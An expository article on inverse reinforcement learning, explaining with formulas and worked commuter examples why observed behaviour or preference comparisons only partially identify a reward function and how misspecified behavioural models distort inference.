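# Partial identifiability of reward functions and robustness to misspecified models of behaviour

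## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. One reason to do this is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should stay polite. Almost any rule an engineer writes for such tasks allows some unintended way of scoring well. Biologists have also used IRL to study animals. Economists study a related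 question under the name of revealed preference, but they mostly consider single choices, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

A person takes the lift to the third floor every morning although the stairs are next to it. She may want to avoid effort, she may want to avoid pain from a bad knee, or she may take the lift out of habit. The first two motives lead to the same act, so an observer could not tell them apart even after watching a thousand more mornings. Habit raises a separate difficulty, because she might prefer the stairs on reflection but press the button without thinking. An observer who assumes that people do what they want would then wrongly conclude that she prefers the lift.

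Inferring a reward from observed behaviour faces two problems, partial identifiability and misspecification. A reward is partially identifiable when several different rewards fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Misspecification occurs when the observer assumes a link from reward to behaviour that differs from the process that produced the behaviour. Assessing how serious either problem is requires a formal framework.

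### The decision process

Most of the theory uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent acting step by step in an environment where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process has six parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; the transition dynamics $\tau$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states; a reward function $R(s,a,s')$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

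A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its overall worth is the expected discounted reward it earns:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity counted from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function is the long-run value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

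$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A star marks the same quantities for the best possible behaviour: $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. The optimal advantage $A^*$ is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

Suppose that taking the stairs gives the commuter a reward of $-1$ now, for the effort, and $2$ one step later, for the improved wellbeing. Taking the lift gives 0, and nothing else depends on the choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stairs have a long-run value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$ and the lift has 0, so the lift's advantage is $-0.8$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the stairs are worth $-0.2$ and the lift is the better action. Her reward function is the same in both cases, which suggests that an observer who has to guess how patient she is will have trouble inferring it.

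### Three behavioural models

An observer infers the reward function of an agent, called the demonstrator, from its behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most IRL algorithms rely on one of three such rules.

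On the optimality model the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest long-run value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

When two actions tie for best, the model does not specify how often the demonstrator takes each. It also assumes that the demonstrator never takes a suboptimal action in any state.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

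$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The 2024 paper calls it a temperature, but a larger $\beta$ means less noise. In the patient commuter's case, with 0.8 for the stairs and 0 for the lift, $\beta = 1$ gives the stairs a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, about 69%. With $\beta = 5$ the probability is about 98%, and as $\beta$ goes to zero it approaches 50%.

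An observer can infer the gap in value between two actions by inverting the formula, since the logarithm of the odds equals $\beta$ times that gap. If a person takes the lift rather than the stairs on nine days out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and their logarithm is about 2.2. The frequencies alone determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so the inferred gap depends on the $\beta$ that the observer assumes. The lift is worth 2.2 units more to her than the stairs if $\beta = 1$, but only 0.44 units more if $\beta = 5$.

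On the maximum causal entropy model the demonstrator is after something slightly different from reward, namely reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum again has an exponential form, with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

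$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\right)}$$

The soft Q-function follows the pattern of the ordinary one, but the value of the next state is a smoothed maximum over the actions available there:

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\text{soft}}(s')\bigr)$$

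In an environment with a single state, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are equivalent, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. They can differ when actions affect later states. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, each leading to a room with two actions. In the first room, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the second, both actions give 1. Both rooms then lead to the same place. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each door with equal probability, because $Q^*$ is calculated assuming optimal later choices, which earn 1 in either room. The maximum causal entropy agent, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, chooses the second door about 58% of the time, because it can act randomly in that room without losing reward. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum causal entropy model as a description of limited rationality with a similar example, in which a traveller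 may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, each of which she could miss.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman asked in 1964 which functions a given control law optimises, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended the problem to Markov decision processes in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given the decision process without its reward, and a policy (or, more realistically, a finite set of observed trajectories), the aim is to find a reward for which that policy is optimal.

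The task of finding a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal has trivial solutions. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

The ambiguity extends beyond these degenerate answers. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone. In that setting, a policy is optimal exactly when the action it takes in every state has at least as high a long-run value as each alternative. With the transition dynamics and the discount factor fixed, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions, so the solutions form a cone with the all-zero reward at its tip. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recasts the problem as finding a plane through the origin that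 has a certain set of points all on one side, and there are usually many such planes.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. They proposed breaking ties among the rewards that fit by choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior policies. Linear programming can find such a reward efficiently. The rule excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a convention that nothing in the behaviour supports. For example, a commuter who barely prefers the lift and one who detests the stairs look the same if both always take the lift.

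A numerical experiment in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows, without relying on degenerate rewards, that a learned reward can closely reproduce the demonstrator's policy and still be wrong. The environment had 10 states and 5 actions, the discount factor was 0.95, and the demonstrator followed a maximum causal entropy policy. The learner was given the exact policy and transition dynamics, so sampling error played no part. After 2,000 steps of numerical optimisation, the learned reward led to nearly the same policy as the true one, but both the learned reward and the values computed from it were incorrect.

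### Rewards that yield the same data

Later work replaced the search for the one right answer with a description of everything that fits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. For IRL, $f$ is the behavioural model and the data are a policy. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable when

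$$f(R_1) = f(R_2)$$

This relation divides the space of all rewards into groups. If the true reward is $R^*$, a sensible learning algorithm with unlimited data will settle on some member of its group, a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = f(R^*)$. The reward is partially identifiable when the group has more than one member. Which member the algorithm returns depends on its tie-breaking rule or its starting point. With the same data and behavioural model, neither a different algorithm nor further processing of the policy can shrink the group, because every reward in it produces the same policy.

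Which rewards can be ruled out depends on what the data are assumed to show. Ng and Russell require only that the observed policy be one of the optimal ones, so the all-zero reward always fits. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate mostly assume that the data show all the optimal actions in each state. Under the all-zero reward every action is optimal, so the demonstrator would sometimes take each one, and a commuter who never uses the stairs rules that reward out. This inference requires the extra assumption that she would sometimes use the stairs if she were indifferent.

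Ambiguity need not do any harm. Let $h$ be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, for example a policy for a robot. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \Longrightarrow \ h(R_1) = h(R_2)$$

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that no data can distinguish give the same result in that use. A building manager predicting how many people will be waiting for the lift at nine o'clock doesn't need to know whether they take it because of laziness or bad knees, but a doctor does. The best-known harmless change to a reward is potential shaping, which adds the discounted "potential" of the next state minus that of the current one to each step's reward. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor. Economists have also studied identification at length in dynamic discrete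 choice, the statistical analysis of repeated decisions over time.

### When the assumed model is wrong

So far the observer's behavioural model has been correct. Now let $f$ be the model she assumes and $g$ the process that in fact turns the demonstrator's reward into behaviour. The data are $g(R^*)$, and the learning algorithm looks for a reward that would have produced them under $f$, so it settles on some $R_H$ with

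$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the model is misspecified. Partial identifiability alone leaves a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, but misspecification can exclude the true reward from that set.

For the commuter in the earlier example, the stairs are worth 0.8 and the lift 0. If she takes the lift on nine mornings out of ten from habit, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$ infers that the lift is worth 2.2 more than the stairs. The observer gets both the size and the sign of the difference wrong, and becomes more confident in this error after watching more mornings.

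Skalse and Abate define which mismatches are innocuous. Given a standard for when two rewards count as equivalent, the model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$ always implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so that the learned reward is as good as the true one, whatever the true one is. They add three conditions. The model $f$ must be able to explain every policy that $g$ can produce, since otherwise the algorithm's response to that policy can't be predicted. The ambiguity of $f$ must be harmless by the chosen standard even when the model is right, and $f$ and $g$ must differ.

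Any model of human demonstrators will differ somewhat from their actual behaviour. The three standard models all describe optimal choice, with or without noise. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They also cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data synthesised under the usual assumptions. A better model of people reduces the error without removing it, so in practice it matters how much model error the inference can tolerate.

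### Two standards of agreement

Both problems require deciding when a learned reward is close enough to the true one. The two need not be numerically equal, since doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent should do. The theory uses two standards. Under the weaker one, two rewards agree if they have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires the same policy ordering, meaning that both rewards rank all policies in the same order by expected discounted reward $J$. Rewards with the same policy ordering always have the same optimal policies, but when there are three or more options, rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the remaining policies differently.

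Say that the commuter can take the lift, the stairs or a long ramp outside, and faces the same choice again each day. Her true reward is 3 for the lift, 2 for the stairs and 0 for the ramp. An observer has learned 3 for the lift, 0 for the stairs and 2 for the ramp. With $\gamma = 0.9$, doing the same thing for ever earns ten times the daily reward:

| Policy | Value under the true reward | Value under the learned reward |
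|---|---|---|
| Always the lift | 30 | 30 |
| Always the stairs | 20 | 0 |
| Always the ramp | 0 | 20 |

Under both rewards, the only optimal policy is to always take the lift, so the rewards are equivalent by the weaker standard, but they rank the other two policies differently. A program that can find the best policy loses no true reward by using the learned one. A program that has to choose between always using the stairs and always using the ramp will pick the ramp and lose 20 units of true reward.

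Skalse and Abate use the same reasoning to explain when to use each test. Checking that two reward functions have the same optimal policies should suffice where one can compute an optimal policy. In most complex environments one cannot, and it may then be better to check that the two reward functions give the same ordering of policies, because the ordering covers the imperfect policies that a real system will end up with.

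### Copying an agent and learning what it wants

How much a wrong reward matters also depends on its intended use, which is often to imitate an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. They noted that the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is acceptable to someone who wants a car to drive like a good driver, because they need the inferred reward only as a means of producing the policy.

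Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 proposed computing a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer, distinguished this kind of apprenticeship from cases where knowing the reward is itself the goal. A researcher who asks what an animal is pursuing needs to know the reward, and so does anyone who wants a machine to act on a person's behalf in situations where the person has never been observed. If the commuter's office moves to a building with no lift, a good copy of her old behaviour won't help decide whether to offer her a desk on the ground floor, because that depends on her knee. Skalse and Abate write mainly with this second purpose in mind, for which partial identifiability and misspecification are both most serious.

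Evidence on how serious partial identifiability and misspecification are comes from theorems, simulations and records of human choices. The theorems are exact, but most concern finite environments and unlimited data. In simulations, the experimenter knows the true reward but tests only the biases she has built in. Records of human choices contain real biases, but nobody knows the true reward to check the inferred one against.

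## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged

Given one reward that fits a policy, we can find all the others by applying every change that leaves the policy unchanged. Potential shaping, successor redistribution, positive scaling and optimality-preserving transformations together account for these changes under the three standard behavioural models. The theorems about them assume finite environments and unlimited data, and most also assume that the agent can reach every state.

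### Potential shaping

Potential shaping begins with a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, its potential. Each step then gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ these additions cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second subtracts $\Phi(s_1)$, which comes to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ after one step of discounting. After $n$ steps only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every path from $s_0$ therefore loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does on the way. Q-values are averages over paths, so for every policy $\pi$

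$$Q_2^\pi(s,a) = Q_1^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V_2^\pi(s) = V_1^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad A_2^\pi(s,a) = A_1^\pi(s,a)$$

Potential shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state, so the differences between those values don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that it subtracts the same potential from the soft Q-values of the maximum causal entropy model. They also prove the converse that a change to the reward is potential shaping if it shifts the return of every path from some state by the same amount, including paths that are impossible in the environment.

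A small example has three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In $s_0$ the agent chooses between two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $x$, where the reward is 0 forever. Action $b$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to $y$, which gives a reward of 2 and then leads to $x$. The agent has no choice in $y$ or $x$. The potentials are 5 at $s_0$, −3 at $y$ and 0 at $x$.

| Step | Reward before shaping | Reward after shaping |
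|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $x$ by action $a$ | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| $s_0$ to $y$ by action $b$ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − 5 = −7.7 |
| $y$ to $x$ | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 5 |
| $x$ to $x$ | 0 | 0 |

Before shaping, $a$ has a Q-value of 1 and $b$ has $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. After shaping, $a$ has −4 and $b$ has $-7.7 + 0.9 \times 5 = -3.2$. Both fall by 5, the potential of $s_0$, so $b$ is still ahead by 0.8. The potential of $y$ has no effect on the choice, because it makes the step into $y$ worse by 2.7 and the step out of $y$ better by 3, which is worth 2.7 when discounted back to $s_0$. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ picks $b$ about 69% of the time under either reward. Yet the two rewards suggest quite different motives, because under the shaped one both actions in $s_0$ have negative rewards and leaving $y$ gives a reward of 5 instead of 2.

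Adding the same constant to every step is a special case of potential shaping. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −10 in every state adds exactly 1 to each reward. The gap between $a$ and $b$ stays at 0.8 only if the agent also keeps receiving that extra 1 forever in $x$. If the episode ended on reaching $x$, $a$ would be worth 2 and $b$ would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, so the gap would grow to 1.7 in favour of the longer route. Skalse and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a potential of zero in any state where the task ends.

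### Successor redistribution

An agent chooses an action before chance settles which state comes next. Its choice can therefore depend only on the average reward over the possible next states. Successor redistribution is any change that keeps this average for each state and action:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0$$

Suppose the commuter rides alone in the lift on 80% of mornings and meets a friend there on the other 20%. Taking the lift might give her a reward of 1 in both cases, or 0 when she is alone and 5 when she meets the friend. The average is 1 either way, so her decision to take the lift doesn't show whether she cares about the company. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a transition that has probability zero, since that reward doesn't affect the average.

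Many papers avoid this kind of ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. Replacing $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every Q-value unchanged, but only under the transition dynamics used to compute the average. If the learner uses the reward in an environment with different dynamics, the replacement can change the Q-values.

### Scaling and optimality-preserving transformations

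Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant $c > 0$:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = c\,R_1(s,a,s')$$

All Q-values and policy values $J$ grow by the same factor, so the best actions and the ranking of policies stay the same. Scaling does change the behaviour predicted by the noisy models. If every reward in the three-state example doubles, the gap between $b$ and $a$ grows from 0.8 to 1.6, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ now picks $b$ about 83% of the time. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore tell the two scales apart.

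An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the set of best actions in each state and may change everything else. Formally, $R_2$ comes from $R_1$ in this way if there is a function $\psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. The function $\psi$ plays the part of a new optimal value function. The left-hand side, an average over next states, is what an action earns if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The condition requires the old best actions to reach the new value $\psi(s)$ and all the others to fall short of it.

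This still allows many different rewards. In the example, if $\psi$ is 0 at $x$, 10 at $y$ and 9 at $s_0$, then the reward must be 10 at $y$ and 0 for $b$, but it can be anything below 9 for $a$. The agent chooses $b$ whether the reward for $a$ is 8.9, which makes the two actions almost equally good, or −1,000, which makes $a$ far worse. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases of optimality-preserving transformations, because each leaves the best actions unchanged.

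### What a policy reveals about the reward

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other. The same holds for maximum causal entropy policies. The "if" direction follows from how shaping and redistribution change Q-values. The proof of the "only if" direction has three steps, given here for the Boltzmann-rational model with a known $\beta$.

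Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead to the same policy. With $\beta$ known, the action probabilities determine the gaps between Q-values in each state, so the gaps must agree under both rewards. The difference $Q_1^*(s,a) - Q_2^*(s,a)$ is therefore the same for every action in a state, and we write it as $\Phi(s)$.

Shaping $R_1$ with the potential $\Phi$ lowers every Q-value in $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the shaped reward has the same optimal Q-function as $R_2$.

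Finally, a Q-function determines the average reward for each state and action, since rearranging its definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,S')\right] = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[V^*(S')\right]$$

The shaped reward and $R_2$ have the same right-hand side, so their averages are equal and they differ only by redistribution. The same argument applies to the maximum causal entropy model, with soft Q-values and a known $\alpha$.

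Counting dimensions confirms that shaping and redistribution together cover every change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, a reward function has $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ dimensions. Skalse and Abate show that shaping accounts for $|\mathcal{S}|$ of these and redistribution for $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|-1)$, with no overlap. Subtracting both leaves $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, which is also the number of independent probabilities in a policy. With 10 states and 5 actions, the policy determines 40 of 500 dimensions. If the reward depends only on state and action, there are 50 dimensions, and the 10 that the policy leaves free are the potentials. This explains why the learner in the 2021 experiment described earlier matched the policy but not the reward.

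An optimal policy reveals less, because it carries no information about the size of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues proved that the full set of optimal actions in every state determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. If $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$, let $\psi$ be the optimal value function of $R_2$. Then no action can earn more than $\psi(s)$, and exactly the optimal ones earn that much, which is the condition in the definition. Conversely, any $\psi$ that meets the condition solves the equation that defines the optimal value function of $R_2$. That equation has only one solution, so the actions that reach $\psi(s)$ are the optimal ones under $R_2$.

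This theorem assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator's tie-breaking rule ever excludes one of these actions, the data no longer determine even which policies are optimal.

In practice an observer has to estimate the policy from trajectories. For the noisy models, this adds little ambiguity. These agents eventually try every action, so unlimited trajectories reveal the policy in every state the agent can reach, and the only extra ambiguity is about the reward on transitions it can never reach. An optimal demonstrator, however, avoids many states it could reach. The reward in those states can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make a detour through them worthwhile. If an unvisited region contains a large reward, the step leading into it must carry a large enough penalty to offset that reward.

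### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward preserve the ordering of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. These three changes preserve the ordering because redistribution does not change the value $J$ of any policy, scaling multiplies every value by a positive constant $c$, and shaping subtracts the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, from every value.

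The reason why no other change works lies in the geometry of policies. For each transition, add up the discounted probabilities that a policy makes it at each time step. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, and the value of the policy is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. If the best and worst policies under $R_1$ differ in value, then any third policy has the same value under $R_1$ as some mixture of the two. If $R_2$ ranks all policies in the same way as $R_1$, the third policy and that mixture also have equal value under $R_2$. The third policy therefore lies at the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so $J_2(\pi) = c\,J_1(\pi) + d$ for some constants $c > 0$ and $d$.

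If taking the lift, stairs and ramp earns daily rewards of 3, 2 and 0, always taking the stairs is worth as much as taking the lift two-thirds of the time and the ramp one-third of the time. Lowering the reward for the stairs to 1 would break this tie without changing the order of the three pure options. The ranking of all policies, including mixtures, therefore determines the relative sizes of the rewards.

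Potential shaping and redistribution explain the constant $d$. The reward $R_2 - cR_1$ gives every policy the same value. Consider a policy that takes every action with some probability and so visits every state. No action can be better or worse than this policy's average in any state, because taking it more often would then change the value. Each action's Q-value therefore equals the state's value $V(s)$, and the average reward for each state and action is $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')]$, which is what potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$ adds on average. So $R_2$ is $R_1$ after scaling, shaping and redistribution. If all policies have the same value under each reward, the same reasoning works with $c = 1$.

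### A formula for every reward that fits

For maximum causal entropy policies one can write down all the solutions at once, provided that the reward depends only on state and action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised them in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Given the policy $\pi$, every reward that fits has the form

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

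where $V$ may be any function of the state. The formula follows from two equations for soft-optimal behaviour. The policy formula gives $Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = V^{\text{soft}}(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the definition of the soft Q-function gives $Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\text{soft}}(S')]$. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for $R$ yields the closed form. Conversely, whatever $V$ one picks, the resulting reward has $V$ as its soft value function and $\pi$ as its policy.

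In the three-state example with $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes $b$ with probability 0.690 and $a$ with probability 0.310, whose logarithms are −0.371 and −1.171. Three choices of $V$ give three rewards that fit this behaviour perfectly:

| $V(s_0)$ | $V(y)$ | $V(x)$ | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ | Reward in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.171 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −2.829 | 5 | 0 | −4 | −7.7 | 5 |
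| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.171 | −0.371 | 0 |

The top row is the original reward and the middle row is the shaped one. The bottom row's reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, so it contains no information beyond the policy. Under that reward, the agent receives nothing at $y$ and prefers $b$ for its own sake. We cannot tell from behaviour in this environment whether the agent goes to $y$ for the reward there or because going there is itself rewarding.

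The formula also applies to economists' dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, each available action carries a temporary private gain or loss that the observer doesn't see, and the agent takes the action with the largest total value, including this hidden term. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that dynamic discrete choice and the maximum causal entropy model give the same policy and the same soft Q-function when the hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale and $\alpha = 1$. So an observer who records only states and actions can't tell whether the commuter varies her route because she likes variety or because her circumstances differ from day to day.

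Both results concern a limited class of problems, and later work has widened it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the characterisation to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the position and speed of a car. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$, no discounting, and bounded rewards that may change from step to step. Adding $h$ to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged if and only if

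$$h_t(s,a) = \psi_t(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[\psi_{t+1}(S') \mid s,a\right], \qquad \psi_{T+1} = 0$$

for some bounded functions $\psi_t$ of the state. This is potential shaping again, with $\psi = -\Phi$ and no discount. The proof of the "only if" fits in a line. Let $\psi_t$ be the difference between the soft values under the new and the old reward. If the two policies agree, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and writing out that logarithm gives the equation for $h$. An observer who sees only trajectories faces one more ambiguity, since the reward is free on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator hits with probability zero.

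Their result also shows when a narrower class of rewards removes the ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, distance to other cars and fuel use. Changing the weights then leaves behaviour unchanged only if the change amounts to potential shaping on the states and actions that occur. If no combination of the features amounts to such shaping, the behaviour determines the weights. The learning objective is flat in the directions that leave behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, but their error measure ignores these flat directions. More demonstrations do not resolve the ambiguity there, and the observer has to assume that the chosen features suffice, because the behaviour does not establish it.

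### Comparing trajectories instead of watching behaviour

Another way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of trajectories and ask which one is better. The usual model of the answers allows for mistakes in the same way as the Boltzmann-rational model. If $G(\zeta)$ is the discounted reward collected along a trajectory $\zeta$, then

$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1))}}$$

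Skalse and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, people's comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one fragment to another equals $\beta$ times the difference in their returns. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step gives the reward of that step.

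Comparisons of trajectory fragments can reveal potential shaping, which behaviour cannot. Before shaping, action $a$ in the example has reward 1, and with $\beta = 1$ a person prefers that step to nothing about 73% of the time. After shaping, its reward is −4 and the person prefers it less than 2% of the time. If people compare only complete trajectories from permitted starting states, some shaping again becomes undetectable. In the example, shaping lowers the return of the routes through $a$ and $b$ by 5 each, so the difference between them is still 0.8. In general, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states, and arbitrary changes to the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach.

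Comparisons also reveal differences in reward that redistribution hides. In advance, the commuter can only choose whether to take the lift, but afterwards she can compare a morning alone with one on which she met a friend and say whether the company mattered.

People who make mistakes can give more information about their reward than people who don't. A person who always answers correctly will prefer the route worth 1.8 to the route worth 1 every time, and would do the same if the better route were worth 1.1 or 100, so her answers show only which route is better. A person whose answers have noise of the assumed form, with $\beta = 1$, prefers the better route 69% of the time at 1.8 but only 52% of the time at 1.1, so the frequency of her mistakes also shows the size of the gap. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly this form and on asking about each pair many times. Mistakes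 due to tiredness or a careless click need not become rarer as the gap grows, and we could then infer little about the reward from their frequency.

Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, which is not enough to determine the best action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always leads to a trajectory worth 1, and another leads with equal chances to a trajectory worth 0 or 3. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. Replacing the 3 by 1.5 keeps the order of the three trajectories but lowers the gamble's average to 0.75, so the safe action becomes better. Choices between gambles over trajectories would distinguish the two rewards, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices of this kind. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles over complete trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling and the ambiguities already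 present in noisy comparisons of complete trajectories.

### Ordering the sources of data

A source of data $f$ is no more ambiguous than a source $g$ if any two rewards that produce the same data under $f$ also produce the same data under $g$.

| Data, in unlimited quantity | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
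| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same as for gambles; the exact set is unknown |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
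| Ordering of all policies | Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |

Which reward changes leave noiseless comparisons of fragments unaffected depends on the environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never affects the comparisons. In some environments, neither does any change that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero at zero.

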